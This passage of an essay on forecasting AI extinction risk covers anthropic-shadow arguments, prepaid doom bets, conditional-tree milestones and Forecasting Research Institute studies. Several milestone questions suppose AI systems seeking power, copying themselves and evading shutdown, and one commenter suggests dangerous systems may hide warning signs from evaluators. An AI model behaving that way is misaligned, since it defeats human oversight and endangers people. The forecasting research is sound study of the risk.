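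Judging forecasters by the record is equally unfair. Suppose C correctly forecasts a 20% chance of extinction before each of ten dangers. About 11% of civilizations like hers survive all ten. In all of these, readers will find that the events C called 20% likely never happened, and A's forecasts of 0.1% will look excellent.

A list of ten dangerous technologies that humanity has controlled is therefore no evidence that it will probably control AI as well, because survivors could not have compiled a list that included an extinction. Historians can record less severe failures, such as reactors that melted down and drugs that harmed patients, but the missing cases are the ones we could learn most from about extinction.

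But the length of the list might still be informative. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas 2024) compares two ways of studying a Mediterranean diet. In one, a researcher looks for ten people who follow the diet and have reached 100. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this is no evidence for the diet, because he chose people who were still alive. In the other, he picks ten people at random when they are young and all ten live to 100, which would be very good evidence. The members of a surviving civilization have to decide which of these studies their situation resembles.

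### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that survivors are in a position much like David's first study. They were mainly interested in natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and the eruptions of supervolcanoes. Let P be the chance that an eruption happens in some period, and let Q be the chance that humanity survives one. Among the worlds where people are still alive afterwards, the proportion that had an eruption is

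PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

In their example, the chance of an eruption (P) is 50% and the chance that people survive one (Q) is 10%. Of 1,000 planets, 500 have an eruption, and people survive on 50 of those. They also survive on the 500 planets without one. So 50 of the 550 inhabited planets, or 9.1%, have an eruption in their past. Anyone who took 9.1% as the chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

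The factor grows without limit as Q approaches zero, because an eruption that certainly kills everyone never appears in anybody's past. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that people should have no confidence in estimates of such events based on the historical record. The evidence is biased because only some outcomes leave anyone to observe them, which is called an observer selection effect. They use the term "anthropic shadow" for the part of history that nobody could have observed.

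Researchers can avoid this problem for some natural dangers. Astronomers can count asteroids through telescopes, for example, and the number they find does not depend on whether one of them hit the Earth. Nobody has a similar way to count AI catastrophes on other planets.

The shadow seems to make survival useless as evidence about whether A or C is right about D. Everyone who looks back after D will see that humanity survived, whether D cut the risk to 0.1%, as A says, or left it at 20%, as C says.

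### The prisoner who was not shot

The best-known reply is a story by the philosopher John Leslie. A prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty trained marksmen, who all fire and all miss. He has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose, even though he would not be alive to wonder about it if they hadn't missed. If he had thought there was a 1% chance of a secret order to miss, and a one-in-a-million chance that all fifty would miss without one, he should now be 99.99% sure that there was an order.

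Thomas argues that the same goes for a civilization. What people should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on whether they could have had different evidence. He traces the appeal of the shadow to a comparison with fishing. If Sarah's net has six-inch holes, the fact that she catches only big fish tells her nothing about small ones. But if she knows that somebody designed the net to hold every fish in the pond, the size of the holes is evidence that the pond has no small fish. Survivors who reason from the shadow notice that they could not have found a fatal eruption in their past, but they forget to consider their civilization's long survival as evidence.

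Thomas illustrates this with two observers. Jack lives on Earth, many generations after people first appeared. Jill lives on Mars, where volcanoes are no threat, so she would have been alive to see a fatal eruption on Earth. She can therefore count Earth's long survival as evidence that such eruptions are rare. Jack knows everything about Earth's history that Jill knows. They differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and neither fact has anything to do with volcanoes.

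To see what happens to the missing evidence, suppose humanity has lived through eleven periods, only one of which had an eruption, and the chance of surviving an eruption is still 10%. We can then compare two hypotheses about the chance of an eruption in each period.

| Evidence | Which hypothesis it favours |
|---|---|
| One eruption in eleven periods, taking survival as given | 1 in 2, by 3.9 to 1 |
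| Humanity survived all eleven periods | 1 in 11, by 281 to 1 |
| Both together | 1 in 11, by 72 to 1 |

The first row is the correction that Ćirković and colleagues recommend, and it does favour the higher risk. But if the chance of an eruption were 1 in 2 each time, humanity would almost certainly have died out. Together, the two pieces of evidence support the observed frequency of 1 in 11. Thomas says he finds it hard to tell exactly what Ćirković and colleagues are claiming, so they might accept this calculation and say they meant something narrower.

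### The deadly coin

Christopher King (2023), in *Anthropically Blind*, objects on different grounds, arguing that anyone who plans ahead would decide not to reason from the shadow. In his example, a coin has a zero on one side and a one on the other, and the player dies if it lands on one. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, the player states the probability of a one, and her friend Timmy gets cookies according to a Brier-style rule, even if she dies.

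The coin has now landed on zero seven times. A player who reasons from the shadow still says 25%, because she would be dead if she had seen a one and so thinks the zeros have taught her nothing. By ordinary reasoning, a fair coin would produce seven zeros only once in 128 tries, so the coin is probably harmless and the chance of a one is 1/258. If the player chooses her strategy before the first toss and wants Timmy to get as many cookies as possible, she will plan to say 1/258 here.

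King's example works because Timmy gets his cookies whether or not the player survives. If he got them only when she survived, her best answer would be zero, for the reason Lehmann gave. So 25% is the wrong answer under either arrangement. A forecaster can have a strong incentive to say zero even when the evidence is clear, and rewarding her properly would not change the evidence.

A comment under King's essay describes a case where survival tells a player very little about her risk. She tosses two coins of the same kind and dies only if both land on one on the same toss. If she has seen each coin land on one at different times, she knows both are fair. Her risk on the next toss is 25%, however many tosses she has survived. King accepts the calculation but says death has nothing to do with it, because the result would be the same if two ones meant that she found a diamond. Burock (2025),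 in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, argues more generally that this kind of selection can affect any set of things, and that observers are not a special case.

The two coins are a useful model for AI. Suppose a catastrophe requires a system that is both very capable and badly misaligned. If, after D, developers repeatedly built capable systems with good aims and weak systems with terrible ones, they would survive, but they would have little reason to think that D had made them safe.

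### What survival says about A and C

Philosophers have two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who ever live in your world. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also think you are more likely to be in a world with many people, because it has more people you could be.

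If the surviving worlds that A and C describe contain the same number of people, both rules treat survival as ordinary evidence. A gave survival a probability of 99.9% and C gave it 80%, so survival favours A by 1.25 to 1. The rules can disagree when the populations differ, and a risk-ending claim usually implies that they do. If the danger is over for good, the future could be very long and contain far more people than if some danger remains.

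Suppose that five times as many people will ever live if A is right as if C is right. Under the self-sampling assumption, you are then five times less likely to find yourself among the early ones if A is right, so being early favours C by 5 to 1. Philosophers call this the doomsday argument. The self-indication assumption cancels it by favouring the larger population by the same factor to begin with.

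| How a survivor reasons, starting from even odds | A against C, after D and survival |
|---|---|
| From the anthropic shadow | 1 to 1 |
| From ordinary evidence, as Thomas and King recommend | 1.25 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, equal populations | 1.25 to 1 |
| Self-sampling, five times as many people if A is right | 1 to 4 |
| Self-indication, in either case | 1.25 to 1 |

Thomas avoids choosing between the two rules. He thinks people should match their beliefs to known chances in normal situations and should not worry much about what they would believe if they had no idea who they were. He expects other philosophers to dispute this.

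Thomas and King seem to be right that survivors can learn from survival, but this helps A only a little. Someone who started out undecided between A and C would move from 50% to 55.5% in A's favour. Survival matters much more against a forecaster who said that catastrophe had a 95% chance even with D, since it favours A over her by 20 to 1. If she could appeal to the shadow, she could go on saying 95% after every danger that humanity survived. A and B remain tied under every theory of survival.

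### When some people are left

If an AI disaster killed half of humanity rather than everyone, the survivors could still look up who had predicted it. But they might have other priorities, so forecasters might give such scores only a tenth of the usual weight. In principle, a sponsor could offset this by promising to pay ten times as much after a disaster, so that forecasters would again do best by reporting what they believe. Chen and colleagues use the same method for options that a decision-maker is unlikely to choose. However, the sponsor's money would also have to survive the disaster, and no multiple would be large enough if forecasters gave the scores zero weight.

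Scoring could also fail in an existential catastrophe without extinction. If AI systems took control and kept people alive, many people would be left to score the forecasts, but they might not be free to publish the scores or pay anyone.

### Paying the pessimist first

Two people can bet on extinction if the optimist pays in advance. In January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who found Yudkowsky's fears about AI fanciful, sent him $100. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, Yudkowsky has to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. Under the test Caplan later quoted in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, the world has not ended if there are "still biological humans running around on the surface of the Earth".

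If the world ends, Yudkowsky will have had the use of the money, and if it doesn't, somebody will be there to collect. Let p be the probability that AI ends the world before the deadline. If a dollar in 2030 is worth as much to Yudkowsky as a dollar in 2017, after inflation, he breaks even when

100 = 200 × (1 − p)

so p = 50%. He should accept if he thinks doom is likelier than that, and Caplan should offer if he thinks it is less likely.

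But the bet is also a loan for thirteen years. At a real interest rate of i, meaning interest above inflation, the break-even probability is

p = 1 − (1 + i)^13 / 2

| Real interest rate | Break-even probability of doom by 2030 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5% | 6% |
| 5.5% | 0% |

Someone who would otherwise have to borrow at 7% above inflation should accept Caplan's terms even if she thinks AI is perfectly safe. We therefore can't infer Yudkowsky's probability from the bet unless we know what the money was worth to him. With only $100 at stake, he might also have accepted for fun or to make a point.

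The loan matters more in larger bets. Greg Colbourn, who is very worried about AI, accepted the same terms from Caplan, with $250 against $500. He also took €10,000 from Vasco Grilo, who describes the bet in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year. Their bet runs until the end of 2027.

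In the discussion under *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, a critic argues that Colbourn has made a poor deal because he has to set aside more money than he receives to show that he can pay. The critic says that if Colbourn expects the world to end, he would do better to spend that money now on PauseAI, which campaigns to stop AI development. Colbourn answers that his other loans cost about 10% a year. The objection is a serious one for any prepaid bet, because the pessimist benefits only if she can spend the money before the world ends, but the optimist wants proof that she hasn't spent everything.

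Even a perfectly enforced bet of this kind would reflect how likely the bettors think doom is by a certain date, not how well they think a remedy would work. At an interest rate of 2%, Caplan's side of the bet is attractive to anyone who thinks the probability of doom is below 35%. That could include A, if she expects D to arrive in time; B, who thinks there is hardly any danger; and C, who puts the risk at 20% and thinks D is useless. If humanity is alive in 2030, all three would collect on that side of the bet.

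A bet could bear more directly on D if it were conditional on D. A could give C $100 now, and C would return it if D did not happen. If D happened and humanity was alive thirteen years later, C would pay A a larger amount. Ignoring interest, A would want at least $100.10 and C would agree to at most $125, so they could settle on $110. But at 2% interest, $100 would grow to $129 in thirteen years, so an outsider who misjudged a bettor's interest rate by two percentage points could mistake C for A.

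B would also gladly take A's side of this bet. To tell A and B apart, someone would have to arrange a second bet on the risk without D, and C would have to return the money from that second bet as soon as D happened.

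## Milestones and conditional forecasts

A forecaster who will never get a score on extinction can still get one on milestones, which are earlier, checkable events that bear on the final outcome. For example, the average global temperature in 2040 would be a useful clue to whether climate change will have killed or displaced 2 billion people by 2100. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Conditional Trees* to explain the kind of AI milestone they wanted to find, one that people can check within a few decades and that would change a thoughtful person's estimate of the danger.

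M is the milestone and X, as before, is the catastrophe. A forecaster has to give a probability for M and two conditional forecasts, the probability of X if M happens and the probability of X if it doesn't. As with D, these two conditional probabilities, weighted by the chances that M does and doesn't happen, must average to her present estimate for X.

If M would raise her estimate, she must lower it at least slightly if M doesn't happen. The more likely M is, the less it can raise her estimate of the risk. A milestone with a 50% chance can at most double it, and one with a 10% chance can at most multiply it by ten. People find it hard to follow these rules. McCaslin and colleagues' forecasters often began with answers that made "M happens and then humanity dies out" more likely than "humanity dies out", and had to revise them.

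M can be a reliable sign of X without causing or preventing it. That is enough for someone who only wants to learn how dangerous the world is, though a government choosing a remedy needs to know what the remedy would cause.

### How much an answer would teach

McCaslin and colleagues rate a milestone by its value of information, which is how much, on average, learning the answer would move a forecaster's probability of X. They measure the movement with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard statistical measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a forecaster who moves from p to q, it is

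K(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is how much worse she would expect her logarithmic score to be if she had come to believe q but went on saying p. Since she doesn't yet know whether M will happen, she weights the two possible movements by their probabilities:

value of information = P(M) × K(P(X | M), P(X)) + (1 − P(M)) × K(P(X | not M), P(X))

Someone who is already almost certain has little left to learn. If she puts extinction at one in a million, she can give at most a 1 in 1,000 chance to ever learning something that raises her estimate to 0.1%. To compare her with less certain people, McCaslin and colleagues divide her value of information by the most she could possibly gain, which is what an oracle would teach her by revealing whether X happens:

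maximum = −P(X) ln P(X) − (1 − P(X)) ln(1 − P(X))

The result is the percentage of maximum.

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, give numbers that make a convenient example. A worried forecaster puts the risk at 25%. She gives some milestone a 20% chance. If it happens, her estimate will fall to 6.2%, and if not, it will rise to 29.7%. The two divergences are 0.1234 and 0.0057, so the value of information is

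0.2 × 0.1234 + 0.8 × 0.0057 = 0.029

The maximum score for someone who puts the risk at 25% is 0.562, and the milestone reaches 5.2% of that. Now take a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and considers a different milestone, also with a 20% chance of happening. If she would move to 3.37% if it happened and 0.41% if it didn't, that milestone reaches about 9% of her maximum. So a question that scores only 5% or 10% can still have an answer that would make someone cut her estimate by three quarters or more than triple it.

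The measure also applies to a risk-ending claim. A thinks D would cut the risk from 20% to 0.1%. If she gives D an even chance of happening, learning whether it happens is worth 22% of the maximum to her. If she gives it a 2% chance, the figure is 0.9%, although she still thinks D would nearly eliminate the risk. For B and C, who think D would not change the risk, the figure is zero.

All of these figures come from the forecaster's own beliefs, including the conditional forecasts that nobody can score, so A's 22% is no evidence that D works. If she is wrong about how D affects the risk, she is also wrong about how much she would learn from it.

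### Interviews, questions and one strong opinion

Between May 2022 and October 2023, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, along with three superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Thirteen of the experts gave AI more than a 10% chance of causing human extinction by 2100.

Each interview took about an hour. The interviewer asked the interviewee to estimate the chance of extinction, then to name the events that would change this estimate the most, among those with at least a 10% chance of happening by some early date, usually 2030. The interviewee chose the best one, estimated the risk again assuming it had happened, and then did the same for later dates such as 2050 and 2070. Anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions would get $1,000.

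The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters first spent about a minute judging each one. The researchers used these judgments, along with ratings by colleagues who knew the worried experts' views well, to choose a short list. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question. In the end, they rated 13 questions from the interviews and ten of the most popular AI questions from Manifold and Metaculus. The superforecasters' average estimate of the risk of extinction was 0.25%.

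| Milestone | Average chance | Average change in the risk if it happens | Percentage of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response doesn't noticeably help | 6% | × 23 | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of banking, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 16% | × 13 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years until 2030 | 33% | × 2.5 | 1.68% |
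| By 2050, developers try to shut down an expensive AI system because it has sought power | 38% | × 2.4 | 1.59% |
| By 2030, experts think small groups will be able to afford a virus that could threaten extinction | 39% | × 1.9 | 1.37% |

Nine of the 13 interview questions scored higher than every popular question. Among questions due by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a difference that chance would produce about one time in forty. Two popular questions, on whether AI would generate a good film and whether a language model would beat a top chess player, scored 0.00%. The forecasting sites didn't choose the popular questions as signs of extinction, so it is unsurprising that questions from people who looked for such signs scored better.

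The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable. No one could coherently hold the averages in either of the first two rows, because the chance of the event multiplied by the factor by which the risk changes can't exceed 1, and in these rows it is about 1.4 and 2.1. The averages combine one forecaster's strong opinion with the milder opinions of the others. On the question about people shut out of banking and voting, one superforecaster gave the event a 0.5% chance but said it would raise the risk from 0.1% to 10%. Those answers alone are worth 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters must have averaged about half a percent of the maximum.

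Two months earlier, the same superforecaster had made a snap judgment that the question, worded identically, was worth 1.8%. Across the seven forecasters with both sets of answers and all the interview questions due by 2030, the correlation between the quick and considered scores was 0.03, or almost none. For questions due later, it was 0.99. McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between any two questions on the short list and warn readers not to put much weight on the ratings.

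The superforecasters also considered four of the milestones together: the million deaths, the lockout from ordinary life, the power-seeking system and the cheap virus. By then the group's average estimate had risen to 0.94%, because two of the seven who answered had roughly quadrupled theirs. The average would rise to about 10% if all four milestones happened. If none did, it would fall to about 0.3%, which is still nearly a third of the 0.94%.

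### Why success scored so low

Most of the milestones in the study are warnings, because the interviewers asked by default for signs that the risk was rising. A few interviewees proposed developments that might reduce it. One suggested a clever way around the alignment problem. The researchers turned this into a question that required a panel of alignment researchers to agree that a new method had no substantial alignment problems and would not develop any if scaled up. Another interviewee imagined an AI disaster that led the United States, China and others to cooperate closely on alignment. Neither question reached the short list.

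The superforecasters rated the Metaculus question on whether OpenAI will announce by 30 June 2027 that it has solved the core problems of superintelligence alignment. Of the milestones they rated, this is the closest to a claim that a development will end AI risk. It scored 0.28% of the maximum, the highest among the popular questions but less than a twentieth of the top score overall.

A low score can mean that forecasters think the announcement is very unlikely, or that it would hardly change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues' tables give the score without the forecasts behind it, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. For a forecaster who puts the risk at 0.25%, any of the following combinations would produce the same score.

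| Chance that OpenAI announces success | What the announcement would do to her estimate of the risk |
|---|---|
| 1% | multiply it by about 3.5 |
| 2% | reduce it to zero |
| 10% | reduce it by a little over half |
| 50% | reduce it by about a fifth |

The first row belongs there because the value of information counts changes to a forecast in either direction. The announcement might make a forecaster more worried, if they reason that a company confident enough to make it must be close to building a superintelligence.

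Metaculus forecasters were giving the announcement a 1% chance by 2025. If the superforecasters were equally doubtful in 2023, even someone who believed that success would end the risk would have given the question a score of only 0.14%. The announcement's improbability could therefore explain much of a low score.

"No aligned AGI", the question about whether 2070 will arrive without an AGI that experts trust, also scored low, even though it was likely enough to score much higher. The superforecasters gave it a 34% chance, and an event with that probability could reach about 6% of the maximum score if it removed the risk. It scored 0.37% of the maximum because, on average, they would have reduced their risk estimates by only a fifth if it happened.

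McCaslin and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that people who are sceptical about AI risk tend to see alignment as an ordinary technical problem, which engineers will probably solve when they need to. Someone who already expects a solution is in B's position and won't be much reassured when it arrives. Both explanations probably apply to the 0.28%, in proportions that vary from one forecaster to another.

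### What the worried experts wanted to know

Eleven experts who were more worried about AI, with an average risk estimate of 16.8%, also rated some of the questions, and each of those questions got four to six answers. They did not rate the question about OpenAI's announcement. Their most informative question by a wide margin was "No aligned AGI", which scored 14.71% of the maximum, compared with 0.37% for the superforecasters.

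The two groups disagreed about what the answer would mean. The superforecasters' estimates went down on average when they assumed there would be no aligned AGI by 2070, perhaps because they took this as a sign that nobody would have built AGI. The experts' estimates went up by half, presumably because they imagined a world with AGI that nobody could trust. Each reading is reasonable, since the question covers both cases.

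The experts' second choice, at 10.19%, described a world where companies spend enormous sums on AI, alignment looks hard and politicians pay little attention. They also found later milestones far more informative than early ones. Questions due between 2040 and 2070 averaged 5.9% of the maximum, while those due by 2030 averaged 0.63%. This makes it harder to learn from milestones, because the answers these experts consider most informative will arrive decades after their forecasts, and many of the experts expect the danger to come sooner than that.

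Each group was so small that the contrast could partly be noise. The survey also can't separate the effect of expertise from that of attitude, because all its experts were worried and all its superforecasters were sceptical.

### Eleven against eleven

If people disagree about extinction because they expect different things to happen in the next few years, milestones could settle the argument fairly soon. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI risk and 11 sceptics. The concerned participants were experts recommended by the project's funder and the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, including the eight who later rated McCaslin and colleagues' questions, so the two studies are not independent evidence about what superforecasters think.

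The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing and making forecasts. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. Over that time, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Rosenberg and colleagues report that three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4, so at least some of the small convergence was not due to the sceptics' arguments.

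The catastrophe in question was an outcome that nobody can check. Besides extinction, it included a collapse that kept the world economy below $1 trillion a year, or the population below a million, for at least a million years.

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would most change their minds, usually ones that would be settled by 2030. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that a system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. To estimate how much an answer would reduce disagreement between two people, the researchers compared their present disagreement with their expected disagreement after learning it. For a typical pair, the gap would shrink from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

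The researchers had hoped for more, but they point out that a large disagreement probably can't have a decisive question: "If such a question existed, they would already disagree less." The averaging formula shows why. If two people agree on the chance of M, and on what the risk would be with and without M, they must also agree on the risk today.

The argument doesn't apply when two people agree completely about what M would mean but disagree about whether it will happen. Suppose both put the risk at 40% if M happens and 0.1% if it doesn't. Someone who puts the overall risk at 20% must give M a 50% chance, while someone who puts it at 0.12% must give M a 1 in 2,000 chance. When M's deadline arrives, they will agree on the risk, whether or not M has happened. So a decisive question is possible when people make very different forecasts of the same checkable event.

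The participants apparently couldn't find such an event before 2030. They also largely agreed on some of the larger milestones after that. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%, so both will get excellent scores if it happens. They disagreed mainly about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humanity as the main force that determines the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

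Still, milestones might persuade the sceptics more than arguments would. They generally distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning but said they would change their minds if they saw AI systems display dangerous abilities. In the discussion of the institute's summary, one reader suggested that worried people need long arguments only because they are predicting a break with history, which can't have much precedent. Another accepted this but replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records is a strong sign that it is wrong too. The second reader has a point about long arguments in general, but the sceptics earned their records on short-range questions, and the disagreement was mostly about the decades after 2030.

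### Does a warning mean more danger or less?

The worried experts in McCaslin and colleagues' study considered extinction more than twice as likely in a world where AI systems shut large numbers of people out of ordinary life by 2030 as in one where they didn't. Will Aldred questioned this in a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's post about the study. He agreed that such an incident would suggest that AI is more dangerous than people had thought, but said it could also frighten governments and companies into taking the danger seriously, and he didn't see why the first effect should be larger. He added that the most dangerous systems might be good at avoiding any behaviour that would warn people.

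The institute replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, so the result might not mean much. It added that being locked out of a bank account might be the wrong kind of incident to provoke a useful response, or an especially hard one to recover from. It also pointed to the 2023 project, whose concerned participants overlapped substantially with these experts. There, the researchers had asked about a series of escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage. The concerned group expected the risk to be *lower* if that happened, mostly for Aldred's reason.

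So a group of largely the same people can treat one kind of warning as bad news and another as good news. Simple numbers show how easily the sign can change. Suppose our world is equally likely to be dangerous or mild. If there is no incident, the risk is 40% in a dangerous world and 2% in a mild one. An incident has a 60% chance of happening in a dangerous world and a 10% chance in a mild one. Then the overall risk is

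- 13.7% if there is no incident
- 34.6% if there is one and people ignore it
- 17.3% if there is one and the response halves the risk
- 8.6% if there is one and the response removes three quarters of the risk

An incident is good news only if the response removes more than about 60% of the risk. People who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about whether an incident is good news, because they have different expectations of how governments would respond.

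Including the response in the question can make the sign clearer, as in the superforecasters' top milestone. It requires both a million deaths and an expert panel's judgment that the world's response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of similar events. Few people would find that outcome reassuring. But each added condition makes the event less likely, and the superforecasters gave this milestone only a 6% chance.

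The absence of a warning is also hard to interpret. The concerned participants said they would worry less if METR and similar groups found no dangerous abilities by 2030, because AI would have improved for years without showing any. But if Aldred is right about the most dangerous systems, that result could also mean the tests had missed such abilities.

### The questions that are now open

McCaslin and colleagues put their most informative milestones online for anyone to forecast. In Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) series, users forecast the chance that AI will reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100, the chance of each of four milestones, and the risk with and without each milestone. Manifold's *Conditional on the following events, before 2100, will AI cause the human* market covers the same four. Its prices in May 2026 were as follows.

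| Condition | Price of extinction if yes | Price of extinction if no |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of ordinary life before 2030 | 34% | 8% |
| Deep learning revenue doubles every two years from 2023 to 2030 | 13% | 5% |
| Developers shut down a power-seeking AI system before 2050 | 45% | 13% |
| After an AI catastrophe before 2050, the response is insufficient | 66% | 4% |

These prices barely make sense together. The overall risk has to lie between the two prices in each of the first three rows. The second row puts it at 13% or less and the third at 13% or more, so it must be exactly 13%. That would mean deep learning revenue is certain to keep doubling and no developer will ever shut down a power-seeking system. Such odd prices aren't surprising, because few people seem to have traded in the market and nobody can collect on a correct bet that humanity will die out.

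The last row is different because both of its prices assume a catastrophe. The price of extinction given an adequate response is 4%, the lowest in the table. Taken at face value, this means the traders agree with Aldred that a disaster followed by an adequate response would be good news, but with so little trading it is at most weak evidence.

All eight conditions still had a price in May 2026, which suggests that none of the four milestones had settled. Their deadlines are in 2030 and 2050, but some could settle as YES much earlier. The power-seeking question, for example, would do so after a single case in which an AI system that cost more than $5 million did something like hacking, copying itself or taking control of money, and developers tried to disable or destroy it for that reason.

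One of the original 75 questions is due in 2026. It resolves YES if at least two of three things have happened: AI systems have written three review articles published in reasonably good academic journals, AI systems have written three apps in commercial use, and most authors of leading papers in mechanical engineering say they couldn't do their current research without AI. The answer would be some evidence of how capable AI has become, but much weaker evidence of whether people can control it. Among the questions that the superforecasters considered at length, the one about OpenAI's announcement is due next, in June 2027.

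### What a resolved milestone leaves unscored

Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance that METR will discover dangerous abilities at 60%, a sceptic puts it at 20%, and METR discovers them in 2029. The worried forecaster gets the better Brier score, 0.16 to the sceptic's 0.64. If the two of them made a hundred such forecasts about AI, we would learn a good deal about which of them understands the technology better.

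But each of them also forecast the risk with and without the discovery, and those forecasts fare differently.

| Forecast | If the milestone happens | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the milestone | scored | scored |
| Risk of extinction with the milestone | waits until 2100 | void |
| Risk of extinction without the milestone | void | waits until 2100 |

As with forecasts about D, one of the two forecasts is always void, and the other becomes an ordinary forecast of extinction. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on whether people are good at conditional forecasts, even on easier subjects.

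This makes it easy for a forecaster who was wrong about a milestone to keep her estimate of the risk. The sceptic may have said in 2023 that the discovery would raise her estimate of the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 0.4%. When METR makes the discovery, she scores poorly on the milestone, but she can leave her estimate at 0.1% by saying that she misjudged how soon AI would gain these abilities and now thinks they are less dangerous than she used to. A worried forecaster can do the same when a predicted danger fails to appear.

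Writing down the conditional forecasts in advance makes such changes visible. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, sees such forecasts as a way to make people's fuzzy models more legible. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking their forecasters for new estimates of the risk as the questions resolve from 2030 onward, and comparing these with what each person had said they would believe.

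The test would be worthwhile, and people could run it within a few years. It would identify a sceptic who refused to change her forecast after promising to, unless she could point to other news that justified not changing it. If she moved from 0.1% to 0.4%, the researchers would know that she had predicted her own reaction correctly, but not whether the right figure was 0.4%, 40% or zero.

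## Whether accuracy on nearer questions carries over

People who make claims about AI risk usually make other forecasts too, and many of those can already be scored. We could find out who did well on them and trust the same people about AI risk. If one forecaster says a treaty would remove almost all of the danger and another says most of it would remain, we would believe whichever had the better record on elections, wars and AI benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do).

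Forecasters' scores on nearer questions are a guide to their forecasts about AI risk only if the scores measure skill and not just luck. The skill also has to be general, so that people who forecast one subject well tend to forecast others well. And it has to carry over from questions about next year to questions about 2100, and to a kind of event nobody has seen.

The degree to which accuracy carries over can be measured by r, the correlation between people's accuracy on questions that resolve and their accuracy on the question we care about. If a forecaster's record is z standard deviations above average, our best guess is that she is r × z standard deviations above average on the other question. A forecaster with a better record than 98% of her peers is about two standard deviations above average. If r is 0.5, we should expect her to judge remedies better than about 84% of them. If r is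 0.1, we should expect her to do better than about 58%. Nobody has measured r for remedies for AI risk, because that would take scores on both kinds of question, so the evidence has to come from subjects where both can be scored.

### A few months ahead

Scores on short-range questions clearly measure skill. Between 2011 and 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, sponsored a forecasting tournament on world events. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the tournament showed that tracking accuracy can identify people and methods that do substantially better than simple baselines. The superforecasters come from the Good Judgment Project, a team in that tournament. But most of the project's forecasts were made only one to six months ahead, as Luke Muehlhauser notes in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr)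 forecasts tend to be*.

The evidence that forecasting skill is general is weaker. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, warns that superforecasting ability in one field does not necessarily transfer to others, and that experts often forecast their own subjects poorly.

AI progress has been a good test of this. From 2021 to 2023, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of benchmark scores from machine learning researchers and superforecasters. Both groups guessed too low, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, the actual score was far into the upper tail of their forecasts. By the second year, the researchers were better calibrated, while the superforecasters still guessed too low. The researchers could learn from their mistakes because new results kept arriving.

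### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 experts and superforecasters answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Some questions would resolve within two years and others not until 2100. Participants made and discussed forecasts in four stages, with rewards for persuasive arguments and for predicting one another's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

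The median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

Before the 2022 tournament began, two of its organizers and a co-author wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, March 2022) that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and proxies for the long-run outcome are hard to find. One aim of the tournament was to find out whether accuracy on short-run questions could be such a proxy.

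By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
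| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

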